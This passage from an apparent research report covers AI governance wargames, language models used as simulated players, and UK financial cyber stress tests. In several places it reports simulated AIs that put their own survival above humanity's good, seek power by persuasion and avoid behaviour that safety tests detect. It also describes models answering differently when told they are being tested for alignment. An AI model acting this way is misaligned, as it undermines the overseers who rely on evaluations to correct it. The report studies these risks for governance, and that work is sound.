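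5. The facilitator works out the results of all the choices together and tells the teams what happened. Secret moves get a private answer.

In one turn, China might publicly propose joint safety research with Alphabet while secretly breaking into Alphabet's computers to copy its work. The facilitator would compare the two teams' cyber power and roll dice. Each team's other resources are a budget, military strength ("hard power") and influence ("soft power"). The facilitator also scores global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and often falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

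Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses. The teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll typically settles whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending.

The game also has an optional rule for treaties, called the "defection check". After the teams sign, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the parties have put little work into verification. This rule makes the game useful for testing institutional design, because a team that has just spoken in favour of the treaty must decide whether to obey it.

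### What the teams agreed and what broke it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups, among others. In at least 39 of the games, some players worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so.

The teams made several kinds of arrangement:

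| Arrangement | What tended to go wrong |
|---|---|
| A treaty to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly (only a few games) | Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated |
| A hasty deal between the two states near the end | Teams often broke it, and the game closed with a cyber or military conflict |
| A partnership between the US government and American companies | Companies acted behind the government's back |
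| Companies and a government pooling their cyber defences | An attacker with a lucky roll could still steal the research |
| A long-term commitment by the United States | A new president abandoned it after an election |

Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. The victims often found out only near the end, when it was too late to catch up. A theft can also undermine an agreement that nobody has broken. Two states may have accepted a deal because one was clearly ahead, and the deal may no longer suit either once the state that was behind has a copy of the leading model.

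In almost all games, the facilitator asked a team that was about to deploy its final system whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players cared about AI safety in real life and had spent the game talking about it.

Yet games often ended better when the players paused development before anyone had reached human-level AI. These observations are compatible, because players give up less by pausing when nobody has a nearly finished system. They suggest that governments should negotiate early. The negotiations at the end of the games also support this, since the two states usually failed to find terms that suited both under time pressure. However, the facilitators consider an early pause perhaps less realistic than other outcomes.

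Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always require coordination between companies or countries with strong incentives to compete. They think the best chance comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then signing treaties with rigorous verification. They also recommend guarantees that states with opposing political systems can keep their autonomy, whoever builds the most powerful AI first. A state that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack before its rival finishes, and in quite a few games the team in second place attacked the leader.

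They found nationalisation the most effective way to get companies and governments to work together, and want governments to prepare for it early, with safeguards, rather than improvise. The game may overstate how well this works, because the players for China and for its technology company often sat at the same table and acted as one team. After a real nationalisation, the ministry and the laboratory would still have separate staff, computers and habits, so somebody would have to pass information between them.

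Players rarely made audits of AI companies a priority, even though audits would be a natural answer to all the cheating. The limit of two policy actions per turn may exaggerate this, because a team that orders an audit uses half of its policy actions for two years, whereas a real government can audit a company and negotiate a treaty in the same week.

### An illustration: reporting to a rival

This example and its numbers are invented. Two rival companies and their governments agree to report incidents to each other. A company must tell the other three parties within 72 hours of confirming that one of its models has broken into an outside network. In return, it sees everyone else's reports. One team plays a company that is slightly ahead and wants to stay there.

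On the second turn, the facilitator tells the team in a private note that its model broke into a pump manufacturer's network during a test. The team works out that reporting the break-in would lead to an inspection and shorten its lead by three months. If the team hides the break-in and somebody discovers it, the government will halt its research for twelve months. Hiding it therefore loses less time on average if the chance of discovery is below 3/12, or 25%. The manufacturer doesn't know what broke into its network, so the team puts the chance of discovery at 10%.

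The team can exploit the agreement without breaking it. The 72 hours start only when the company confirms the break-in, so the team sets up a six-week internal review. When the rival asks about a rumour, the team invites inspectors and then insists on background checks for all of them. It also reports forty harmless glitches in one day, so that any serious report it has to file later will attract little attention. Meanwhile, it keeps reading the rival's reports and learns which safety problems are slowing the rival down.

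A group with a shared goal might well have approved this agreement, since every sentence in it sounds reasonable. After the game, the drafters can start the clock at the first alert and let inspectors in automatically after two days. They can also require the cloud provider to report break-ins separately. If the provider would notice three in ten, independently of the other ways in which the news might get out, the chance of discovery rises to

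1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

The team would now lose more than four months on average by hiding the break-in, so it is better off reporting it. The facilitator can then give the new text to the same players and ask them to cheat again.

### Playing through AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's exercise has fewer written limits on what players may do, and someone plays the AI. According to the group's *About Us*, it takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the group's scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it considers later events much harder to predict and expects governments to consider extreme moves from then on.

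Local groups also run the exercise. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, moved the start to January 2028. Its roles include the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and the public. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, decides contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about half an hour and represents one to three months.

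In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. He sat across from the players acting as the president and the president's chief of staff, and next to a man who represented the AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to determine what his character valued. His AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it could not have both. It became more capable each round, and the other players had to decide how far to trust it.

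Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, which limits how well he can play one. A real one would presumably find better plans than his. If the human players lose to Adler, their arrangements are weak, but beating him is little evidence of how they would do against something much cleverer.

Most runs end with somebody developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The superintelligence doesn't always follow human intentions, and sometimes governments notice too late and the leading company ends up with the power. Every run has cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a world war.

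AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reports that about 25 runs of the game and comments from more than 100 people informed its scenario. The group's "About Us" page puts the number of runs at "more than a dozen". The writers worked forward step by step until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Games can help with this kind of writing because players try things that a writer may not think of, and rival players will object to a plan that only works if everyone else does nothing.

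However, the games helped shape the story, and the story now provides their starting scenario, so neither confirms the other. That scenario includes a theft by China, so play begins after one successful cyberattack.

### Runs that tried a pause

A player in two later runs has described how participants in each handled an agreement to pause AI development. In the first, the American president was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected a real one to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, while the United States and its companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

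China had little to bargain with in the second run. The United States had more computing power, and neither its government nor its leading company cared much about the danger. Even friendly countries such as Brazil refused to back China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought the Chinese team could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. But the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time.

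Two runs are too few to show how likely a pause is. The first assumed a president who wanted one, so it tested whether a pause would help but not how to bring one about. The contrast between the runs does suggest that an agreement depends heavily on the leading country, since the country behind will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. The second run also exposed a gap in the companies' safety tests, which were meant to detect flagrant misbehaviour. The AI, which sought power but had some ethical limits, avoided such behaviour. Companies can't report a danger that their tests don't detect, however good the reporting agreement is.

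In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo defends the plan's verification scheme in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments can declare to each other, and that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up. If the deal collapses, the rivals can use kill switches to destroy the computing capacity each has added since signing.

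A team in such a game might consider cheating on the treaty. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that it would not be worth trying. One reader of the group's blog objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China could sign the treaty, run its secret project and come out ahead even if the project failed. The objection is a good one, because a cheater also benefits when others comply. But it does not show that China would cheat, since the treaty also slows China's open projects, and discovery of the secret one could end the deal.

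A commenter on the plan's announcement raises another problem. If researchers discovered a method so efficient that it needed little hardware, and both governments knew it, each could use it without the other noticing, and inspecting large data centres would no longer verify much. The games should also include a few hostile players to test the kill switches. A state that has added little computing power since the deal has less to lose from triggering them, so it may have an incentive to declare that the other side has cheated.

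### How much the rules decide

The main objection to these games is that their designers build the result into the rules, which is partly true of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and they report that governments usually react too late. The players' choices contributed to this result, since they could have acted early and mostly did not, but the rules penalized delay.

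The dice can have the same effect. If each deployed system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that the world stays safe falls to 64% with two systems and 51% with three. A facilitator who watches many games will see that races between several developers end badly more often, even if the players make no mistakes. This may well be true of the real world, but the evidence would have to come from outside the game.

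The choice of teams matters too. Early tests of Intelligence Rising suggested that players who neither did advanced AI research nor governed it directly had little influence, so the designers left those roles out. The designer of The Endgame, a newer game for about 40 people, also dropped the European Union after the players representing it found little to do. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which describes The Endgame, raises the concern that having only two states perhaps presupposes conflict between them. A cloud provider or a power company might also have little to do in a ten-year race, but security coordination depends on both.

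Much also depends on the game master's judgement. A reader of the same piece who had also played the AI Futures Project's exercise wished that both games could respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the results were limited by the quick decisions the game master had time to make. Outsiders also struggle to check such decisions. Another reader, who wanted to help build an online version of the AI Futures exercise, commented on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* that they had found "precious little mechanical information" about it.

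The usual defence of these games is that they reveal strategies, not probabilities. This works well for the cheating company in the illustration, because anyone can read the agreement and see that the clock starts at confirmation. The loophole is real however many teams would use it. The defence works less well when a strategy succeeds only because the facilitator allowed it. In the run with the worried Chinese government, the AIs gained power largely by persuading people, and the player who described the run doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive. A statement that defections are "common" is even weaker evidence about real states, since the facilitator tells the teams how easy it would be to cheat.

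An assumption built into a game can still turn out to be right. Intelligence Rising's designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected in order to unsettle players. By 2024, they found that this faster pace had been surprisingly accurate.

Another weakness of the account of the 43 games is that the same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and interpreted the results, as they acknowledge. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who ran none of the games, led the analysis. Each facilitator first answered three questions in writing alone, and then all three grouped the answers together. But the facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and had client reports for about a quarter, so they had to rely on memory for many of the others. They had also been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

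Their observations about China need particular caution. They found that the Chinese team usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the American team and behaved more predictably. But no in-person game took place in China, and most players came from Europe and the United States, so the finding mostly reflects how those players imagine the Chinese government.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run similar games, so that people can compare the results. A smaller check would take almost no effort. After a game, the organisers could give the teams' sealed actions for one turn to a second facilitator who had not been in the room. If the treaty survives under one facilitator and collapses under the other, the outcome depended on the facilitator's judgement and not just on the players' actions.

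## Controlled experiments and language models as players

Giving the same moves to a second facilitator is a small controlled experiment, because only the facilitator changes. The same method could show which of two institutional designs works better, if some teams played under each. No published experiment appears to do this for AI security arrangements. One obstacle is the number of players needed, and some researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, as cheap substitutes for people.

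### Setting up a fair comparison

In the incident with the stolen access key, the cloud provider warns only the contact its customer has registered under design A. Under design B, it also warns the duty desk at the national cyber agency, which must alert any organisation under attack. The outcome is the time until someone at the electricity distributor who can disconnect equipment hears about the attack. If no such person has heard after four hours, the run counts as a failure.

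The organisers should draw lots to decide which teams play under which design. If the teams could choose, the experienced ones might prefer design B, which would then look better than it is. Each facilitator should also run both designs equally often, since a facilitator's rulings can decide a game.

The organisers also have to fix the outcome before the first run. A two-hour exercise offers dozens of things to count, such as phone calls, disagreements or requests for a lawyer. If the designs do not differ at all and the organisers test 20 independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is

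1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Twelve people in one room also count as one observation, not twelve, because they all hear the same clever remark.

### Forty runs of each design

Suppose the warning fails to arrive in four runs out of four. This looks conclusive, but if the true failure rate were 40%, four failures in a row would still happen with a probability of

0.4⁴ = 0.026.

If something happened in all four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency, the 95% confidence interval for how often groups would do it is about 40% to 100%. At any rate below about 40%, it would happen in all four runs less than 2.5% of the time. Fewer than half of all groups might therefore do it.

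Comparing two designs takes many more runs. Say the warning fails 60% of the time under A and 30% under B. The organisers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one (statisticians call this 80% power). The usual approximation for the number of runs of each design is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. That is about 40 runs of each design, to detect a change that halves the failure rate. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% would take about 170 of each.

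Eighty runs is more than the 52 in the earlier stage of RAND's series. With 12 players and two hours per run, 80 runs take 1,920 hours of players' time. They also require 960 different people, because anyone who has played once already knows that the billing department is closed.

Organisers can reduce the number of runs needed by timing the warning, which gives more information than recording only whether it arrived. If the times have a standard deviation of an hour and design B delivers the warning an hour sooner on average, about 16 runs of each design are enough, though the organisers must decide in advance how to treat runs in which the warning never comes. They could also have each team play under both designs, with a different scenario each time, but the team will have had some practice by the second game.

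Large randomised exercises with people are possible. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams for a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The organisers randomly varied how accurate a new AI weapon was, how well its crew was trained, and whether China wanted to escalate. China's attitude changed what the teams did, but the other two factors had no detectable effect. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, it had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 30%.

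### A tabletop exercise without people

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe an early system for automating such games, called Snow Globe. A turn works like this:

1. A moderator program, the "control", presents the situation to the players.
2. Each player is a language model with a written persona, such as a lawyer or a data scientist. It receives the record of the game so far and writes what it would do.
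3. If several players form a team, one of them combines their answers into a joint response.
4. In games where the players' plans affect each other, the control, also a language model, writes a story of what happens when everyone carries them out.
5. The result goes into the record, and the next turn begins.

Real crises also include events that no player ordered. Hogan and Brennen got the control to generate such events by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions.

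One test of Snow Globe simulated HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which participants respond to a random AI incident and then to random injects. A small group of people may need twenty minutes or more for a game, while the simulation took less than a minute. However, a single model played the whole group, so there were no hand-offs between participants. Snow Globe could include hand-offs because it can give each player a separate and incomplete record. A simulated cloud provider would then know about the two hundred machines while the simulated developer did not.

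*AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025), a later system, comes closer to comparing ways of organising a response. It automates a card game in which five defenders have ten turns to uncover four hidden stages of a cyberattack. Liu and Anwar tested eight team structures. Some had a leader, some mixed experts with beginners, and some told members to challenge each other. Each structure played 30 games and won between 6 and 10. Chance could easily produce that spread, and telling a 20% win rate from a 33% one would take about 170 games per structure.

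Looking things up made a clearer difference. When the defenders could respond to a failed move by consulting invented news reports about similar attacks, their wins across all eight structures rose from 65 to 129 out of 240. This may overstate the value of good information, because the moderator, who knew the hidden cards, wrote the search queries and may have leaked hints through them. All the defenders also shared one conversation, which developers and electricity distributors do not do in practice.

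### The players' objectives

In 2026 War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, published an account of a wargame between two AI-run nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own agendas and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two countries again avoided war. In the third version, the experimenters gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and this time the players used nuclear weapons.

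Earlier work had led the experimenters to expect escalation from the start. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and 95% of the games included tactical nuclear strikes. Players chose from a fixed list of moves and could win by gaining enough territory. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Deadlines also seemed to affect play. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, but it escalated much further in games with one and won six of eight. Only some scenarios had deadlines, however, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Payne also considers 21 games too few for firm statistics.

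An experiment reported in War on the Rocks suggests that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. However, the experimenters ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. Testing every combination of the two differences would help to settle this. Half the games would have an explicit objective, and within each half, some players would choose from a list and others would write freely. With 40 games for each of the four combinations, AI players could finish all 160 in hours.

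An experiment on security coordination would have the same problem. A simulated cloud provider told to limit harm to the public will probably call the agency at once, while one told to keep its customers may wait. The organisers should therefore compare designs A and B under several versions of the companies' goals, because B is a weak design if it is better only when everyone wants to help.

Models may respond more to a stated goal than to a description of character. In a political game on Snow Globe, armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had the goal of avoiding war at all costs, and in 14 of 20 when both put national aims first. Lamparth and colleagues also had language models play their Taiwan game. They found no significant difference when they described every simulated player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath".

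Even a sentence unrelated to the crisis can change the result. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7. Every model's score fell, one almost to zero. A model playing a company might likewise report every incident immediately if it thinks the exercise is testing its ethics. Designs A and B would then both look perfect, and researchers couldn't use the results to compare them.

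### Two security councils

In December 2023, George Mason University directly compared people and a language model in an exercise about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two versions of a US National Security Council committee, one made up of people and the other with GPT-4 playing every member. Both received the same background and injects. A team of staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

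The human committee threatened force, imposed broad sanctions and used offensive cyber operations. GPT-4 reacted more defensively and looked for ways to reduce tensions. China backed down in the game against the human committee, but attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan, in the game against GPT-4.

The game is weak evidence that toughness deters an attack, because each committee played only once. The Americans who played China may also have expected it to think as they would, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. The game doesn't establish that language models are cautious either, given what Payne's newer models did in a different game.

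GPT-4 proposed measures that the human committee had not considered, such as contingency plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid. The human players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such proposals if somebody had raised them. In a coordination exercise, a model could similarly list organisations that the players had not thought to warn. The model would not need to behave like a person to do this, and people could judge each suggestion on its merits.

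### How closely models match people

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often simulated and human teams chose each of 21 actions in the Taiwan game. The simulated teams did not differ significantly from the human teams on 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with the newer GPT-4o, so more capable models did not match people better. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, even when the instructions stressed discussion, which the researchers describe as "farcical harmony". This is a serious weakness for studying coordination failures, which often begin with a disagreement about whose job something is. However, a single model wrote every player's lines in a discussion, and separate models with private information might argue more.

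In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same crises and lists of options as groups of MBA students. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students' choices about as often. Agreement was highest in a wildfire scenario with roles such as Amazon, a power utility and the federal disaster agency, which are closer to AI security than the roles in a dispute over Greenland. The wildfire scenario had only one round, so its absence from the second may explain part of the decline. Students playing a power utility may choose differently from the people who run one.

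In an experiment comparing designs A and B, the models need to get the difference between the designs right, even if they get individual decisions wrong. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of 156 published studies in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. So even if simulated teams do better under design B, real teams might not. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of news headlines, and found that models could recover the direction of an effect but not reliably its size.

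Both tests used ordinary psychological tasks, and the models' training data probably contained many similar examples. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot stand in for people in situations too far from that data. An AI agent's weekend attack on an electricity distributor through a cloud provider may well be such a situation.

Running a model more times does not correct this bias. War on the Rocks compares it to a butcher's thumb on the scale, where weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, in which researchers run some of the experiment with people and use the results to correct the simulation. For example, suppose simulated teams warn the distributor 50 minutes sooner under design B, but a smaller set of matched exercises shows that the simulation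 overstates the benefit to human teams by 30 minutes on average. The corrected estimate would be 20 minutes.

This still takes a lot of people. If simulated and human results have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulated runs reduce the number of human runs needed by only

0.5² = 25%,

from 40 per design to 30. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 8, but nobody knows the correlation for exercises of this kind.

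### Comparing rules

The closest template for comparing institutional designs comes from economics. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had four simulated buyers and four simulated sellers trade under five different rules, with everything else kept the same. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a central program matches them. In a continuous auction, traders arrive one at a time and accept an existing offer or post their own. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random. The table gives the share of possible gains from trade that traders achieved under these three rules.

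| Rule | Average of four models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 89% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| Continuous auction | 72% | 89% | 81% | 35% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56% | 57% | 33% | 81% |

The rules matter, but the best rule depends on the model. A researcher who used only Claude Sonnet would have recommended the continuous auction, which was the worst of the three for Gemini. Simulated comparisons of security arrangements should therefore use several models.

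The call market resembles a hub such as CISA, but its high average is only limited evidence for central coordination. A program does the matching in the market, so the experiment leaves out much of what can go wrong with a real hub, which might close, lose staff or ask for a legal order.

Results can depend as much on the scenario as on the model. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five AI agents share a fishery and can make their own rules for it. Self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few to feed everyone. A reporting system might similarly work with one incident a week but fail with fifty in a night, so experimenters should vary the rate of incidents.

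Some simulations already include AI companies and governments. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) built simulated actors from public records and tested whether they could predict whom a policy would help or harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77. Separate agents, one for each actor, scored 0.65, and three rounds of messages between them raised this to 0.70. In this test, splitting the problem among agents made the predictions worse, although it may look more realistic.

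Le and colleagues also let the agents propose joint projects. None of 77 coalitions included both the United States and China, but 37 of 72 did when the instructions told the agents to cooperate across that divide. The designers of a study of a crisis hotline between the two countries could therefore get almost any answer they wanted by changing the instructions. In another case, the simulated Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other to supply computing power to researchers. The real companies did contribute, but separately, through a federal programme. The simulation identified the right companies but the wrong institution, which is a serious error in a test of coordination.

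### An office that is closed until Monday

Simulated organisations also lack most of the obstacles in the invented incident. A language model reads the billing department's mail as soon as it arrives, even on a Friday evening. It is never unreachable on a flight, and no colleague discourages it from using the word "incident" in e-mails. The experimenters can program in such obstacles, for instance by delaying each message for as long as a real duty desk takes to answer. But they need the real response times first, and a drill is a better way to get those.

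Models are more useful for preparing an exercise with people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to find faults in an experiment before anyone takes part, by reading their reasoning to check whether they understood the questions as intended. Organisers could do the same with designs A and B. If half the simulated cloud providers take "notify the customer" to include notifying the authorities, the organisers can fix the wording before they invite 960 people.

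In some cases the model may be the real responder. War on the Rocks expects that teams of people and AI will increasingly make strategic decisions together, and considers AI decision-makers worth studying in their own right. If a cloud provider leaves its overnight alerts to an AI agent, an experiment can use that agent, with the same instructions and permissions, and send it the warning 40 times under each design. The results would apply directly to the provider's side of the hand-off, but the experiment would still need a real person at the distributor for the agent to try to wake.

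## Stress tests in the financial sector

British banks' supervisors can require them to show that important services would survive a cyberattack, and can have a red team break into their live systems. Cloud providers, by contrast, can decline to join a drill or send someone who isn't allowed to switch anything off. The second US exercise of 2024 used a financial scenario, but the UK authorities run a programme of tests and have begun to add frontier AI to it.

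### The longest acceptable disruption

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, runs a stress test of how financial firms cope when their computers fail. A stress test checks whether an institution or system still works under severe but plausible conditions. In the best-known kind, supervisors examine whether a bank has enough capital to absorb heavy losses, but capital does little to help a bank that can't send payments because its computers have failed.

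The standard for this test is an impact tolerance, the longest acceptable disruption. In March 2021 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the whole financial system, set one for payments. The system should be able to make every payment by the end of the day it is due.

For example, an employer might pay wages on a Friday. If its bank's computers fail at nine in the morning and recover by three, the wages can still arrive that day and the system stays within the tolerance. A much shorter failure late in the evening could breach it. The employer's bank, the payment system and the workers' banks all have to finish by the end of Friday, so a delay at any hand-off between them also counts.

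The first test showed that the rule was too simple. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) explains that rushing to meet the deadline can do more harm than missing it, and that a bank may be unable to recover until a shared system does. The committee revised the tolerance in March 2023 to allow for both cases. Firms are still supposed to plan for them, for example by preparing to extend customers' overdrafts if wages arrive late.

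Banks also have to set tolerances for disruption to their own important services. They had until March 2025 to show through testing that they could stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, and banks that couldn't were expected to invest until they could.

### Two rounds of the test

The stress test is voluntary, which is surprising given the powers behind it. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the Bank invites all systemic firms (those whose failure could damage the wider system) to take part in rotation. Companies it does not regulate can join as observers and advisers.

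In the 2022 round's scenario, an attacker with an insider's help changed the payee details at two firms at once, sending money to the wrong accounts. The firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. Participants worked through the scenario on paper and shared their results with supervisors, and the test was not pass-fail. The scenario assumed that prevention had already failed. Finextra reports that the European Central Bank made the same assumption when it tested 109 banks, but its aim was to see how well individual banks would respond and recover.

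The 2024 round was about wholesale markets, where financial firms trade with each other. In the scenario, a cyberattack had corrupted the data used to exchange money and securities after a trade, a step called settlement. Participants worked through three versions. In the first the attack was suspected, in the second it was confirmed, and in the third it lasted longer. They supplied data on the effects and discussed their responses in workshops.

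This makes the test a tabletop exercise with better numbers. It differs from the American exercises in what firms are expected to do afterwards. Breeden and Mackinnon told firms to include the relevant findings in their own testing, and to show supervisors a plan for fixing problems that would satisfy their boards. Participation is voluntary, but even banks that don't take part can't easily ignore the lessons.

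### Safe to reconnect?

When a bank is attacked, other banks may disconnect from it or from shared systems to protect themselves. Once the bank has dealt with the attack, the others want an outside party to confirm that it is safe before they reconnect. The most useful finding for coordination in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) is that participants thought this confirmation might take longer than the impact tolerance allows.

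Suppose a bank finds an intruder at ten on Tuesday morning, disconnects, and removes the intruder by two in the afternoon. Before it reconnects, the other banks ask for an independent check by a security firm, which takes until Thursday. Unless there is a workaround, Tuesday's and Wednesday's payments are late. This is a coordination failure, but it is hard to blame anybody because the affected bank was quick, the other banks were careful and the security firm was thorough. A tabletop exercise that ended when the intruder was removed would have missed the problem.

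Disconnecting can also disable the workarounds. A bank may plan to process its most important payments by hand, then find that doing so requires the connection it has cut. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggest that firms explore a reduced connection with less risk of infection. They also want technology and business staff to discuss the choice together beforehand, since the people who can cut the connection may not know which markets depend on it.

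A second problem was that some participants misunderstood a rule. They chose not to process any transactions during the disruption, partly because processing them would make it harder to sort out the records later, and partly because they believed the rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from putting some customers first. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which wrote those rules, replied that giving priority to payments that matter for financial stability was unlikely to break them, and that rigidly processing payments in the order they came in was more likely to do so. A short exercise can reveal this kind of misunderstanding, but only the regulator could correct it with authority.

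The tests also found gaps in what firms knew about each other:

- Service providers could lend to customers whose transactions had not settled, but did not know enough about those customers' finances to say whether they could meet the demand in a long incident.
- All participants understood the Sector Response Framework, the system of committees and plans through which the industry responds together. But the customer relationship managers who might hear about an incident first did not necessarily know it.
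- Most participants did not fully understand the payments tolerance itself, although their scenario modelling was mature.

After the 2022 round, Breeden and Mackinnon asked the industry to review how it makes joint decisions out of hours and to define who could make a decision if the relevant committee could not meet quickly enough. The invented duty officer with no power to sign an order faces a similar problem.

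### Rehearsing with the whole sector

The stress test runs over many months, which gives participants time to gather data but puts little pressure on them to make decisions. The UK tests decisions under pressure through sector-wide simulations called SIMEX. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England co-chairs with the trade association UK Finance, commissioned the 2018 exercise, according to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019).

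The 2018 simulation took months to prepare. On 9 November, 29 firms and market infrastructures (Data Protection Report, 2019) responded to a prolonged cyberattack in real time. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* describes a second part in "slow time", in which participants worked out the effects of a long outage at one of the world's most important banks. The combination is clever because the live day tests communication, while the slower part can reveal problems that would hardly show in a single day, such as a growing backlog of payments.

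On the live day, participants also rehearsed a committee in which senior people from the authorities and the industry meet during an incident. FStech's *Bank of England tests UK’s resilience to major disruption* reports that the 2022 simulation lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms. The scenario in the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) was an infrastructure failure so serious that the sector had to shut down completely.

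International exercises also involve hand-offs between governments. In 2026 the G7 simulated a major cyberattack on all seven members at once. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, and the sessions tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops (Bank of Canada, 2026). A similar exercise in 2024 focused on how the authorities communicate.

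The named participants were all public bodies, so the exercise could show much more about whether authorities in London and Ottawa can reach each other than about whether a bank can reach its AI supplier. G7 finance ministers also discussed AI directly in May 2026. Japan's finance minister said they had agreed to exchange more information in light of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to a press conference summary in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

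### Breaking into a working bank

In threat-led penetration testing, a red team attacks a firm's live systems using real attackers' methods. The UK's version is called CBEST and the European Union's is TIBER-EU. Typically, researchers first study who might attack the firm and how. A small control group at the firm then agrees on what the red team may do and can stop the test if it threatens customers. The defenders don't know about the test, so the organisers can see whether they notice the attack.

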